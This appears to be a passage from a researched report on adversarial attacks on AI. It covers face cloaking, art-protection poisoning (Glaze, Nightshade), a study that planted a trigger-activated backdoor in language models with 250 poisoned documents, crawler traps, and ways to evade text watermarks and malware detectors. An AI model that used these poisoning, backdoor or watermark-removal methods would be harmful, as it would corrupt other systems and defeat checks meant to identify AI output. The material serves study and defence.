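Lawmakers can also restrict the cameras. Since February 2025, EU law has forbidden the police, with some exceptions, to identify people in public in real time by their faces or bodies. This protects even people who have never heard of adversarial patterns, and a software update can't undo it. But a legislature can narrow the protection, as Germany did in July 2026 when it changed its law to allow real-time face recognition at railway stations in particularly risky situations. The EU rule also concerns identification, so it may not cover software that only detects that someone is lying on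 the ground, as some systems do.

### Clothes as protest

Many designers say that defeating the camera is only part of their aim. Weckert wants to teach people about surveillance and show them that they can resist it. Bluewin reports that designers value their clothes less for protection than for raising public debate about surveillance.

The complaint that these patterns don't last matters less to a demonstrator who wears one on a shirt to start a conversation. Like a slogan, the pattern can attract attention without stopping a camera, so the demonstrator can be happy even after an engineer makes it useless for hiding.

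The answer is weaker when a company sells the clothes as protection. Someone who fears arrest may take risks in them that he would otherwise avoid. Jennifer Bell, who studies fashion at the Nottingham School of Art & Design, says that hardly any of these products have been tested in real conditions. Buyers should at least know which software the designer tested the pattern on, whether he used a real camera, and how often the pattern failed. Weckert is open about which software he used, and Swearingen acknowledges on the product site that the scores come from digital tests.

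If the purpose is protest, success means changing what police and companies do. Some of this change is happening with Flock, whose opponents have held rallies in 44 states. Several towns have said they will stop using its cameras. In August 2026 the company announced new safeguards against misuse and said it would keep data for a shorter time. These changes had stronger reasons behind them than clothing, including police officers who used the cameras to stalk their partners. Flock's chief executive said the company was still signing contracts quickly.

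## Can people spoil the data that AI systems learn from?

Some people try to spoil what face recognition systems learn about them by slightly altering their photographs before posting them online. A company that copies the photographs then stores a false version of the face. If this works, the company fails to recognise the real face, even when the person wears ordinary clothes instead of a patterned shirt designed to fool the camera. Artists use similar tools to stop image generators from imitating their work.

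People can use data poisoning for protection. When a company takes pictures without asking, the people in them or the artists who made them feel free to spoil them.

### Moving a face

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, describe a program that changes the list of numbers by which a recogniser knows a face. It takes a photograph of the user, say Alice, and one of somebody who looks very different. It then looks for a small change to Alice's photograph that brings its numbers as close as possible to the other person's:

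$$\min_\delta \; D\big(\Phi(x_T),\, \Phi(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{with} \quad |\delta| < \rho$$

Here *x* is Alice's photograph, *x*_T is the other person's, and δ is the change, which the researchers call a cloak. Φ is the network that produces the lists of numbers, *D* is the distance between two lists, and ρ limits how visible the change can be.

Suppose a recogniser used only two numbers per face. Alice's real face is at (1, 1), and the cloak moves her online photographs to (9, 9), so the company files her there. When a street camera films Alice at (1, 1), the nearest face on file is Beth's at (3, 2), and the system reports Beth. This works only if the company has enough other people on file. In one test, the cloaks protected the user 68% of the time when the recogniser had two people on file and over 99% when it had more than six.

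Alice doesn't know which network the company uses, and cloaks made with one ordinary network moved the face much less in another. Shan and colleagues made the attack much stronger by using adversarial training, a method invented to defend classifiers, on the network that computes the cloaks. A network trained this way ignores many fragile patterns, and a change that still moves its numbers tends to move other networks' numbers too. Protection rose from 34% to 100% against Amazon's face recognition service, and from 0% to 100% against a service called Face++.

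That test used 82 photographs of one of the researchers. Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) tried Fawkes on a far larger collection in *LowKey* and found it gave little protection. They also pointed out that police often look through a list of the 50 closest matches, so keeping the right name out of first place isn't enough.

Their own tool, LowKey, pushes the photograph's numbers as far as it can from the originals, in four networks at once, rather than towards another person's numbers. It does this for both the altered photograph and a blurred copy, so that a company can't undo the change by blurring the picture. The table shows how often two commercial services matched a new photograph to the right person when 100 of the 530 celebrities in the collection had protected their online pictures.

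| Service and test | No protection | With Fawkes | With LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, closest match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, 50 closest matches | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, closest match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

### Why the photographs can't keep up

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that LowKey's apparent success in protecting the people in photographs can't last. The group included Carlini and Tramèr, who had already broken many image defences.

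They argue that once a company copies Alice's altered photograph, she can't change that copy, but the company can try any method on it, now or in ten years. This gives the company the advantage of moving second. Ageing won't protect her either, because a recogniser trained on pictures of a person at 20 can still recognise them at 30. The cloak therefore fails if the company finds even one recogniser, built at any time in those years, that resists it.

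If Alice switches to a better tool, the company can ignore her new photographs and keep using the old ones. She also can't query the company's private system to check whether it recognises her. The company can test its system against these tools, because anyone can download Fawkes or use LowKey's website.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested two ways for the company to exploit this. In the first, the company trains its recogniser on pictures altered by the tool. They ran Fawkes and LowKey on photographs of 265 celebrities and trained a recogniser to give the altered and unaltered pictures of each person similar numbers. They then tested it on other celebrities who had altered all their online photographs. Before this training, the recogniser got 55% to 77% of new pictures of these users wrong, compared with 8% for unprotected people. Afterwards, it did no worse on users of the tools than on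 anyone else.

This is much easier than ordinary adversarial training, where the attacker can look at the finished model and adapt, because here the attack never changes. The researchers also trained a detector on pictures of 25 people, and it found 99.8% of the altered pictures of 20 other people. The police could use such a detector to pick out people who are trying to hide.

The second way is to wait for newer recognisers. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised the error rate of only one of the seven recognisers tested, the one it was built to fool. An update in April 2021 fooled its new target every time and worked on several older recognisers, but failed against MagFace, which had come out a month earlier. LowKey worked against MagFace and all the other standard recognisers. It failed against one that the researchers built from CLIP, a general image model that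 OpenAI released in the same month as LowKey. That recogniser misidentified about 16% of new pictures of LowKey users, compared with 8% of pictures in general.

LowKey's developers could have updated it to fool CLIP, but this wouldn't have helped anyone whose photographs were already in a company's files. The researchers showed this with Fawkes. A recogniser was wrong every time when all of a user's photographs carried the new cloak, but in only 6% of cases when half of them still carried the old one.

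To see how quickly attacks in general become less effective, researchers made adversarial examples against four image classifiers from 2015 and tested them on later classifiers. One from the end of 2015 got 8% of the altered pictures right, while one from 2020 got 57% right, although nobody had trained it to resist the attack.

A company might hesitate to use a more robust recogniser if it made more mistakes with unaltered pictures. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoided most of these extra mistakes by running the most accurate recogniser first and the robust one only when the first gave a low-confidence result, which happened with under 2% of unaltered pictures.

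Their tests were in some ways easier for the company than real conditions would be, because only one person at a time used a tool and the pictures were tidy portraits of celebrities. A tool that gave each user a secret, random kind of cloak might also stop companies from training against it, though nobody had built one and companies could still wait. But the tests also favoured Alice, because all her online photographs were cloaked. A single unaltered picture greatly reduced the protection, and most people have some that they or their friends posted years ago.

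The argument seems right for faces, as long as the company is allowed to keep the photographs it has collected. A law that forced it to delete them would remove its chance to defeat the cloaks later, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need legislation rather than better cloaks. They also worry that the tools leave some people worse off, because someone who would never have put their face online might do so if they trust Fawkes, which had over 500,000 downloads.

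MagFace and CLIP were built to improve face recognition and image models, not in response to cloaks, and the cloaks stopped working as a side effect. CV Dazzle makeup became useless in much the same way.

### Disguising a painter's style

In 2022, people began training image generators to imitate particular artists. With an open generator, a cheap graphics card and about 20 pictures by one illustrator, someone could train a model in under 20 minutes to draw in that illustrator's style. Artists asked the Chicago group behind Fawkes for help, and *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes the tool they developed together.

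Fawkes hardly worked on paintings. A face recogniser keeps mainly what distinguishes one person from another, but an image generator must be able to redraw the picture, so the numbers it uses to represent the picture also describe the objects, their positions and the colours. A cloak that spreads its changes across all of these doesn't change the style much.

Nobody can define mathematically which of the numbers stand for style, so Glaze finds them indirectly. It has a generator repaint the artwork in a very different style, such as that of a Van Gogh oil painting. The new version shows the same scene, so most of the difference between the two sets of numbers must come from the style. Glaze then looks for a barely visible change to the original that moves its numbers towards those of the repainted version. A generator trained on pictures altered this way learns to associate the artist's name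 with a style closer to Van Gogh's.

The researchers asked more than 1,100 people, mostly working artists, to judge attempts to copy an artist's style. They rated the attempt a failure about 5% of the time without Glaze and about 93% of the time with it. When the copier had three unprotected pictures for every protected one, the figure was still 87%. More than 92% of the artists were willing to post the altered pictures on their own websites, and almost a third would have accepted changes that anybody could see.

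Shan and colleagues also tried the training method that had defeated Fawkes. It weakened the cloaks, but the generator's pictures became so poor that the protection was still rated successful nearly 89% of the time. They explain that a recogniser only has to rank the right name first, so a small shift in how it represents a face does no harm. But if a cloak shifts the style slightly, every picture the generator makes is slightly wrong, and customers who want a particular artist's work will notice.

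In 2024 Robert Hönig and colleagues, again including Carlini and Tramèr, reported that simple methods could get round Glaze and similar tools. One method was to add random noise to the protected artworks, then run them through an ordinary program that enlarges and sharpens pictures, which removed much of the cloak along with the noise. The Glaze researchers had tried something similar, but they had trained the generator on the noisy pictures and cleaned up its output, whereas Hönig's group cleaned the pictures before training. People who compared the imitations often found them nearly as good as ones made from unprotected art.

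The Glaze team responded with version 2.1, which it said was more resistant to this attack. As with Fawkes, the update protects only what artists post afterwards. But temporary protection may be more useful to an artist than to someone hiding their face. More than 81% of the artists surveyed said that their style had changed during their career, and half of those cared less about people copying their old work. For an artist whose style keeps changing, a few years of protection could last as long as they care about a style being copied. Established artists gain less, because people can already train on the work they posted before Glaze existed. Shan and colleagues acknowledged this limit, admitted that somebody would probably defeat the tool, and described it as a way to gain time until laws catch up.

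### Teaching a generator that dogs are cats

Glaze protects one artist from one imitator. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) is meant to damage the generator itself for everyone who uses it, so that its developer has a reason to leave artists' work alone.

Somebody who wants to spoil what an image generator learns about one word, such as "dog", has to outweigh only the training pictures for that word. Developers train generators on hundreds of millions of pictures, but few of them relate to any one word. In a popular collection of 600 million, only about 0.1% have captions that mention dogs, and over 92% of nouns appear with fewer than 240,000 pictures each.

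The simplest way to spoil an image generator's training data is to post pictures of cats captioned as dogs. Between 500 and 1,000 of these were enough in the researchers' tests, but a program that checks whether captions fit their pictures can easily filter them out. Nightshade instead slightly alters real photographs of dogs so that the generator's numbers for each one match those for a typical cat. To a person, each picture still fits its caption. Each poisoned picture has more effect than an ordinary one because the poisoned pictures all push training in the same direction, while ordinary pictures of dogs vary a lot and partly cancel each other's influence.

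About 100 poisoned pictures made Stable Diffusion XL, then an advanced image generator, draw something other than the requested object or style 85% of the time. The damage spread to related words, so if "dog" was poisoned, a user couldn't avoid the problem by asking for a puppy or a husky. Poisoning 250 words with 100 pictures each made the generator's output for other requests much worse too.

These numbers depend on how the developer trains the model. In the tests on Stable Diffusion XL, the researchers updated an existing model with just 100,000 new pictures. If 0.1% of those showed dogs, there were only about 100 clean dog pictures to the 100 poisoned ones. The 25,000 pictures that spoiled the whole model would have made up a fifth of the update. In tests with a smaller model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed rose in proportion to the number of clean ones and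 averaged about 2% of the clean pictures related to the word. If that held for the collection of 600 million, spoiling "dog" would take at least 12,000 poisoned pictures, which many users might manage together but one artist couldn't.

The effects of poisoned data are hard to remove. After a model had learned from 500 poisoned pictures, the researchers trained it on another 200,000 clean ones, and the attack still worked 84% of the time. The filters they tried also did little. Checking whether captions matched their pictures caught 47% of the poisoned ones but reduced the attack's success by less than 4%. Having a program rewrite all the captions didn't help much either, because it usually described the altered pictures of dogs as dogs.

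The researchers suggested that a developer might do better with a filter trained on Nightshade's own output. LightShed, which Hanna Foerster and colleagues presented in 2025, takes a similar approach. They used the public tools to produce pictures with and without the tools' alterations, and trained a network to reconstruct what had been added. The network can recognise a protected picture and subtract the alteration. It detected Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy. Like the company that trains against Fawkes, the LightShed researchers could make as many examples as they wanted, because the tools are free to use.

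Shawn Shan, who led the work on both Glaze and Nightshade, replied that such tools remain a deterrent even when people can get round them. This is more convincing for Nightshade than it would be for Fawkes, because an artist who doesn't want companies to train on her work gets what she wants if a filter removes her pictures. Shan and colleagues had made this point, describing a detected picture as one with a "do-not-train" label that companies would obey in their own interest.

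LightShed weakens that argument, because it can clean altered pictures so that developers don't have to discard them. The remaining deterrent is the expense of checking and cleaning every picture in a huge collection, and the risk of missing some. The expense may be small for a large company, since a trained network can process a picture quickly, whereas Nightshade needed about a minute and a half on a powerful graphics card to alter each one. There is no public evidence that Nightshade has damaged a commercial generator. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, but nobody outside the companies knows how many altered pictures reached a training set.

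### What 250 documents can do

Opponents of AI companies took more encouragement from a study of language models in October 2025. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute studied how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

Their trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned from these documents would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The researchers tested four model sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A hundred documents didn't work reliably, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For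 the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

In these tests, an attacker needed a roughly fixed number of documents, whatever the model's size. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain *share* of the data, which would make bigger models safer. Almost anybody can put 250 documents on the web, but getting a developer to select them for training is harder, and the study didn't test that.

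Nightshade needed more poisoned pictures as the amount of clean data grew, but the number stayed the same here, probably because the trigger hardly ever appears in ordinary text. An image generator learns what a dog looks like from many clean pictures, and the poisoned ones have to outweigh them. With a made-up trigger, only the poisoned documents teach a language model what should follow it, so adding more ordinary text doesn't weaken their effect.

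The poisoned models still worked normally for anyone who didn't type the trigger, so the study doesn't show that 250 documents can ruin a model's general ability. To make a model bad at programming, an attacker would have to outweigh the enormous number of correct programs in its training data, and would probably need more poison as that number grew. The researchers chose a behaviour that is easy to plant and measure, and left open whether the result holds for much larger models or for more complicated behaviours such as writing insecure code. Developers also train their models further before releasing them, which may weaken a backdoor.

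### Poisoned feeds and traps for crawlers

In January 2026 The Register, a technology news site, reported on a campaign called Poison Fountain. Its anonymous organisers, some of whom reportedly work for AI companies, want to damage machine intelligence, which they regard as a threat to humanity. They ask website owners to pass the campaign's poisoned text to crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training. Much of the text is computer code with small, hard-to-spot errors.

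The 250-document study inspired the organisers, but it didn't test what they are attempting. Faulty code has to compete with all the correct code in the training data. A developer can also run a program to see whether it works, remove near-copies, or favour code from projects that many people use. Because the feed is public, a developer can download samples and train a filter on them, much as Foerster's group did with Nightshade. Nobody has published evidence that the campaign has made any model worse, though a small effect would be difficult for outsiders to detect.

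Other website owners try to trap the crawlers. Nepenthes, which a pseudonymous developer released in January 2025, is a program that generates an endless series of nonsense pages that link only to one another. It delivers them slowly, so a crawler wastes time and collects useless text. The developer told Ars Technica that most major crawlers had been caught in it, though OpenAI's had escaped. This shows that the program affects crawlers, but not that it affects models. Operators can limit how many pages their crawlers take from one site, and simple nonsense is among the easiest text to filter. The trap also uses the website's own computing power, and its developer warns that a site running it may disappear from search results.

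Traps have an advantage over altered photographs because their owners can change them whenever crawlers learn to avoid them. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, uses this advantage in its AI Labyrinth, released in March 2025. It shows suspected crawlers a maze of AI-written pages, reached through links that human visitors don't see. The pages contain real scientific facts rather than poison, because Cloudflare didn't want to spread misinformation. They waste the crawler's time and help to identify it, since a visitor who follows several hidden links in a row is almost certainly a program. Cloudflare can then block that crawler on the other websites it protects.

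## Can detectors of AI-made text and images keep up with evasion?

A crawler is less likely to collect machine-written pages if its operator can recognise them. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* that machine-written text is often worse training material than human writing, so AI companies want to recognise it even when nobody has set a trap. Teachers want to know whether a student wrote an essay, and newspapers want to know whether a photograph is real. They all need software that recognises the output of another AI, and some people try to make that output pass for human work.

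A detector can look for traces that the generator leaves by accident. The generator's developer can also add a hidden mark or attach a signed record of where the file came from.

### Traces that generators leave by accident

Trained detectors are classifiers that learn from texts by people and by language models. Other detectors use an existing language model to measure how predictable a text is, since chatbots tend to choose likelier words than people do. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the measuring model would have to choose between at each step.

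Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) collected more than six million texts from 11 language models for *RAID*. Measured with one model, the average perplexity, or unpredictability, was 9.1 for human texts and 3.4 for ChatGPT's. But it was 14.0 for texts by MPT, an open model without chat training, so a detector that looks for predictable text would misclassify them as human.

They then tested 12 detectors. They set each one to wrongly flag about 5% of human texts and counted how many machine texts it caught. The table shows four of the detectors.

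| Detector | GPT-2 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | MPT | All 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large, trained on GPT-2's texts | 96% | 54% | 34% | 53% | 57% |
| Binoculars, which measures predictability | 69% | 100% | 92% | 45% | 80% |
| GPTZero, commercial | 39% | 99% | 97% | 25% | 67% |
| Originality, commercial | 99% | 98% | 90% | 58% | 85% |

Nobody had altered these texts to evade detection. The first detector did badly on GPT-4 text because it had been trained only on GPT-2 text. Users of open models can also defeat a detector unintentionally by turning on a setting, available in many of these models, that makes repeated words less likely. Turning it on lowered detection accuracy by up to 38 percentage points.

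Dugan and colleagues also altered the texts in 11 simple ways, without looking at how any detector worked. One change to individual characters cut Originality's detection rate from 85% to 9% but hardly affected GPTZero's. Replacing words with synonyms cut Binoculars' rate from 80% to 44% but raised Originality's to 97%. Someone who alters a text without knowing which detector will check it may therefore make it easier to catch.

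### Marking text as the model writes it

A language model scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token at random according to them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' watermark changes the scores just before this choice. For each new token, a program uses the previous token to seed a random-number generator, which divides the vocabulary into new green and red lists. The program then adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token.

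With δ = 2, this multiplies the odds of a green word by *e*², or about 7.4. If several words would fit and the green ones have half the total probability, the watermark raises their share to 88%. After "Barack", the model might give "Obama" a probability of 99%. Even if "Obama" is red and every other word is green, the model still writes it 93% of the time. The watermark therefore mainly affects the choice between words that would fit about equally well, so it does little harm to the text.

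Anyone who knows how the program makes its lists can recreate them and count the green tokens in a text. A person who has never heard of the lists will use green tokens about as often as their share of the vocabulary, γ. If a text has *T* tokens and *G* of them are green, the detector calculates

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

The score *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds what a human writer would produce. In one example, a quarter of the vocabulary was green and the text had 36 tokens. A person would have used about 9 green tokens, and the model used 28, so *z* is about 7.3.

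Kirchenbauer and colleagues put the chance of such a text arising without a watermark at 6 in 100 trillion. Their calculation assumes that the count follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for extreme results in a short text. The exact chance is about 1 in 20 billion, which is still tiny. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also warns that *z*-scores produce more false alarms than expected. Repetition can cause false alarms too. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article about him will collect a green token every time it gives his full name. The detector can prevent this by counting each pair of tokens only once.

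With a threshold of *z* = 4, the detector caught 98.4% of watermarked 200-token passages. Most of those it missed were highly predictable, often because the model was reproducing text from its training data. Some watermarked computer code is hard to detect for the same reason, since there may be only one sensible way to write the next line.

This method needs the developer's cooperation. Someone who runs an open model on his own computer can simply leave the watermark out.

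### Signing the file

Signed records work differently, because they are attached to the file rather than found in its content. The best-known standard is Content Credentials. The camera or program that makes a picture computes a fingerprint, a short number derived from the whole file, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later alters the picture, its fingerprint no longer matches the signed one.

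Forging a signed record requires the secret key, but anyone can remove one by taking a screenshot, which creates a new file without it. Signed records are therefore more useful to a photographer proving that her picture is genuine than to a newspaper trying to spot a fake. As long as most genuine pictures have no record, a missing one means little. A valid signature also doesn't show that the scene was real, since somebody can use a signing camera to photograph a fake image on a screen.

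### Rewriting the text

A text watermark survives a good deal of editing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a strict version in which half the vocabulary is green and the model never uses a red token. Suppose an editor who knows the lists changes 200 tokens out of 1,000. Each change can turn that token and the next one red, so at most 400 become red. At least 600 stay green, which still gives a *z* of at least 6.3.

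Rewriting the whole text works better. Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues built DIPPER, a language model that paraphrases entire paragraphs, and found that it easily evaded existing detectors. Their paper *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023) also proposes a defence. A company that runs a text-generating model would store everything the model writes, then check a suspicious text by searching for stored text with a similar meaning, which a paraphrase is supposed to preserve.

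Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) responded in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* by having DIPPER repeatedly paraphrase its own output. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a watermark detector caught 99.8% of the original texts, 80.7% after one paraphrase and under 20% after five. Krishna's search found almost every text after one paraphrase but under 60% after five. The search also requires storing every conversation, which threatens users' privacy.

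DIPPER's rewriting sometimes damaged the text. People rated 70% of its versions highly for keeping the meaning and 89% highly for grammar. A spammer would probably accept the errors, but someone forging a news article might have to correct them by hand.

Images can lose their watermarks in a similar way. In Erasing the Invisible, a 2024 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, teams tried to remove invisible watermarks from pictures without spoiling them. The winners used other AI models to reconstruct the pictures and removed 95.7% of the watermarks with little visible damage. In one half of the competition, they didn't know which watermarking method they faced. The watermarks' designers had no chance to respond, so the result doesn't show how much better later methods could do.

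### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit on how well any detector can perform. They measure performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The limit depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between the two kinds of text. If two sources produce every possible text equally often, TV is 0. If they never produce the same text, it is 1. Suppose it is 0.2. Whatever texts a detector chooses to flag, it can flag at most 20 percentage points more of the machine's texts than of people's. If it flags 1% of human texts, it catches at most 21% of machine texts. Averaging this ceiling over all possible false alarm rates gives

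$$\text{AUROC} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2} + TV - \frac{TV^2}{2}$$

When the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68. A teacher could catch 90% of machine-written essays while accusing 1% of honest students only if TV were at least 0.89.

The proof holds for any two sources, so the argument depends on how large TV is and whether it is shrinking. Nobody can measure TV directly, because there are too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues roughly estimated it by replacing every token with one of five symbols, then comparing the symbol patterns in web pages with those in texts generated by four sizes of GPT-2. The estimated distance was smaller for larger models.

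This is weak evidence about today's chatbots, because GPT-2's developers trained it only to imitate web pages. Companies now train chatbots further to be helpful and polite, which can make their writing less like people's. In RAID, the chat versions of models were generally easier to detect than the versions without chat training. A watermark is also designed to increase TV, so the limit allows reliable detection of watermarked text until somebody paraphrases it.

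### Why more text helps

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied that a detector often has more than one text to judge. Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of a program's posts and 40% of a person's, which is a total variation distance (TV) of 0.2 if the posts differ in no other way. Judging a single post by this phrase gives the right answer 60% of the time. Among 100 posts from the same account, about 60 will contain the phrase if a program wrote them, and about 40 if a person did. Someone who attributes the account to a program when more than 50 posts contain the phrase, and otherwise to a person, will be right about 98% of the time.

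The total variation distance (TV) between two collections of independent texts approaches 1 as the collections grow, as long as the two sources differ at all. The number of texts needed to tell the sources apart rises with 1/TV², where TV is measured between single texts. If the difference between the program and the person were half as large, it would therefore take about 400 posts to be equally sure.

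In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, a simple detector's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it classified two texts at a time. Longer texts had a similar effect. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but detection still improved as texts got longer.

Both results are correct, but they apply to different cases. A social media company that suspects an account can check hundreds of its posts, while a teacher may have only one short essay and a newspaper only one photograph. The reply also assumes that the texts are independent. If an account's posts are all about the same thing, each adds less new information, so the company needs more of them.

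### What sets the pace?

Detectors could be falling behind because people evade them or because new generators leave different traces. The GPT-2 detector failed on GPT-4 for the second reason, and a study of deepfakes (realistic fake pictures, video or sound) also suggests that cause. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Nuria Chandra and colleagues collected material that had circulated online in 2024 and tested openly available detectors on it. Compared with older tests, the detectors' AUROC was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for sound and 45% lower for pictures. Most of the people who made these fakes presumably wanted to fool other people and didn't know the detectors existed.

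Detectors trained on some of the new material did better, and so did commercial ones, though none matched human experts in forensic analysis. Retraining can help even more with text. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which nine teams competed on the RAID collection. The two best teams caught 99.3% of unaltered machine texts and 97.7% when the test included altered ones, again with 5% false alarms. But the teams could train on all the models and kinds of alteration in the test, and had the code for the alterations. One team's detectors, which had not been trained on RAID, caught only 57% of the unaltered texts.

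Detectors also did well in a more realistic test. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), by the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, tested three commercial detectors and an older open one. The best, from the company Pangram, almost never flagged human text as AI-made or missed AI-made text, even when a tool had altered the text to make it look human. Results from 2023 therefore understate how well today's commercial detectors work.

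Training against attacks has improved some detectors. RADAR's developers trained it against a paraphrasing program, a form of the adversarial training that works for image classifiers. In the RAID benchmark, RADAR lost under 4 points to paraphrasing, while GLTR, an older detector based on how predictable a text is, lost 15. But RADAR caught only 71% of unaltered texts, so resisting an attack didn't make it good at recognising text from unfamiliar models.

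New generators seem to force updates to trained detectors more than evasion does. Developers release these generators mostly to please customers, but each release makes more work for detector companies, even if nobody is trying to evade detection. Pressure on watermarks comes mainly from attackers, since a developer can put the same watermark into each new model.

Evasion works better when the attacker can test the text against the detector first. Sadasivan and colleagues found that an older trained detector caught 92% of paraphrased texts at a false alarm rate of 1%, but only 80% when the attacker could make ten versions and submit the one with the lowest detector score. A company that keeps old posts can check them later with a better detector, as it can with cloaked photographs, but a teacher usually has to decide about a student's work within a few weeks.

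### Accusing the innocent

A detector's false alarms can do more harm than its misses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are machine-written, and a school uses a detector that catches 85% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 85 guilty students and 45 innocent ones. If the students who cheated alter their essays so that the detector catches only 9% of them, it flags 9 guilty students and the same 45 innocent ones, so five out of six of the accused did nothing wrong. Even a false alarm rate of 0.5% would leave four or five innocent students to defend themselves.

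In 2023 The Washington Post tried a new detector for teachers, which flagged an innocent student. The Register reported the same year that a professor had frozen students' grades after ChatGPT's replies indicated that it had written their papers. Chatbots can't reliably identify text they generated, so those replies were worse evidence than a poor detector's results.

Weixin Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that several detectors were biased against people who write in English as a second language, and RAID's results support this. Collecting more essays from such a writer may make a false alarm more likely, because more text reduces random error but doesn't correct a detector's bias. If an honest student uses the suspicious phrase from the earlier example 60% of the time, a test on 100 of her essays together will almost certainly mislabel them as AI-written.

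Someone can also frame an innocent writer. Sadasivan and colleagues describe a teacher who asks a chatbot to paraphrase a student's essay. If the company stores all its chatbot's output, a search for the essay will then find the paraphrase, making the student look like a cheat. This worked every time in their tests. They also worked out parts of a watermark's green lists by querying the model a million times, which let a person write text that the detector classified as the model's output. An enemy of the model's developer could use this to make the model appear to have written something offensive.

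Dugan and colleagues oppose any use of detectors to discipline people until testing standards improve. Mistakes do less harm in some other uses, such as filtering training data, where a company may lose some human-written pages.

### The EU's marking duty

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark the text, pictures, video and sound it produces so that software can recognise them as AI-made. Systems on the market before that date have until 2 December 2026 to comply, an extension that EU lawmakers agreed in May, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50* (2026).

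Hamit (2026) explains in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* that the extra time doesn't apply to the Article's other duties. Businesses that publish deepfakes must already label them visibly. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has properly reviewed it, and a spelling check doesn't count. People who use AI for private purposes have no such duty, and nobody has to label material made before August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

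The EU AI Act leaves companies some choice about how to mark their output. Mondaq's *The EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Are Now Live* (2026) says the method must be effective, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in June 2026, and about 190 companies and organisations had signed it by the end of July. Signatories combine signed records with invisible watermarks, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Using both helps because a screenshot removes the signed record but may leave the watermark, and the record can still identify a text too short or predictable to carry a watermark.

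The duty may make detection much easier when nobody tries to prevent it. A student who copies an essay from a chatbot that marks its output will be easy to catch if the teacher has access to the right detector. If the student paraphrases the essay, or writes it with an unmarked open model on their own computer, the teacher is left with the older methods and their false alarms. Mondaq's *European Commission Publishes Draft Code Of Practice On AI Labelling And Transparency* reports that the first draft of the code expected providers to forbid users to remove the marks, but that will do little to stop users who want to avoid detection.

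## Do criminals and armed forces attack AI the way researchers do?

Spammers and malware authors have been trying to evade detectors for a living for more than twenty years, while a student who paraphrases an essay may try it only a few times. If the methods in research papers are useful outside the laboratory, spammers and malware authors should have been among the first to use them.

Malware authors have had plenty of practice at evading detection. *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that the security company Kaspersky detected about 21.6 million different malicious files in 2018 and 33.4 million in 2020. Older antivirus software recognises a file by its signature, a pattern an analyst has extracted from a known sample. A malware author can evade this by encrypting or repacking the program, which changes the file but not what it does. Learned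 detectors instead look for properties that many malicious programs share, so they can sometimes recognise a file that no analyst has seen.

### Malware has to keep working

Drebin, a malware detector for Android apps, turns each app into a long list of ones and zeros. One entry records whether the app asks for permission to send text messages, and another records whether its code reads the phone's identity number. A linear classifier then scores the list, and an attacker who knows the classifier's weights can easily work out which entries to change.

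But the attacker has to turn the changed list of ones and zeros back into an app that runs and still does its damage. If the app steals money by sending text messages, it has to declare permission to send them, and deleting the declaration causes an error when the app runs. People who attack image classifiers don't have this problem, because almost any set of pixel values is a valid picture.

Malware authors find it safer to add material to a file than to remove it. They can put unused code in an Android app, or append material to a PDF without affecting what happens when somebody opens it. In 2019, security researchers got malware past Cylance's AI-based antivirus product by adding text from a harmless program. Adding material doesn't always work, though. MalConv, a neural network that reads Windows programs byte by byte, processes only about the first two megabytes, so anything appended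 after that doesn't affect its result.

Another method avoids the problem of turning numbers back into a program. Weilin Xu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm that randomly deletes, inserts or replaces parts of a malicious PDF. The attacker opens each new version in a sandbox, an isolated computer, to check that it still does harm, and submits it to the detector. He keeps the working versions with the lowest malware scores and repeats the process with them until one gets through. This method requires many queries to the detector but doesn't use its gradients.

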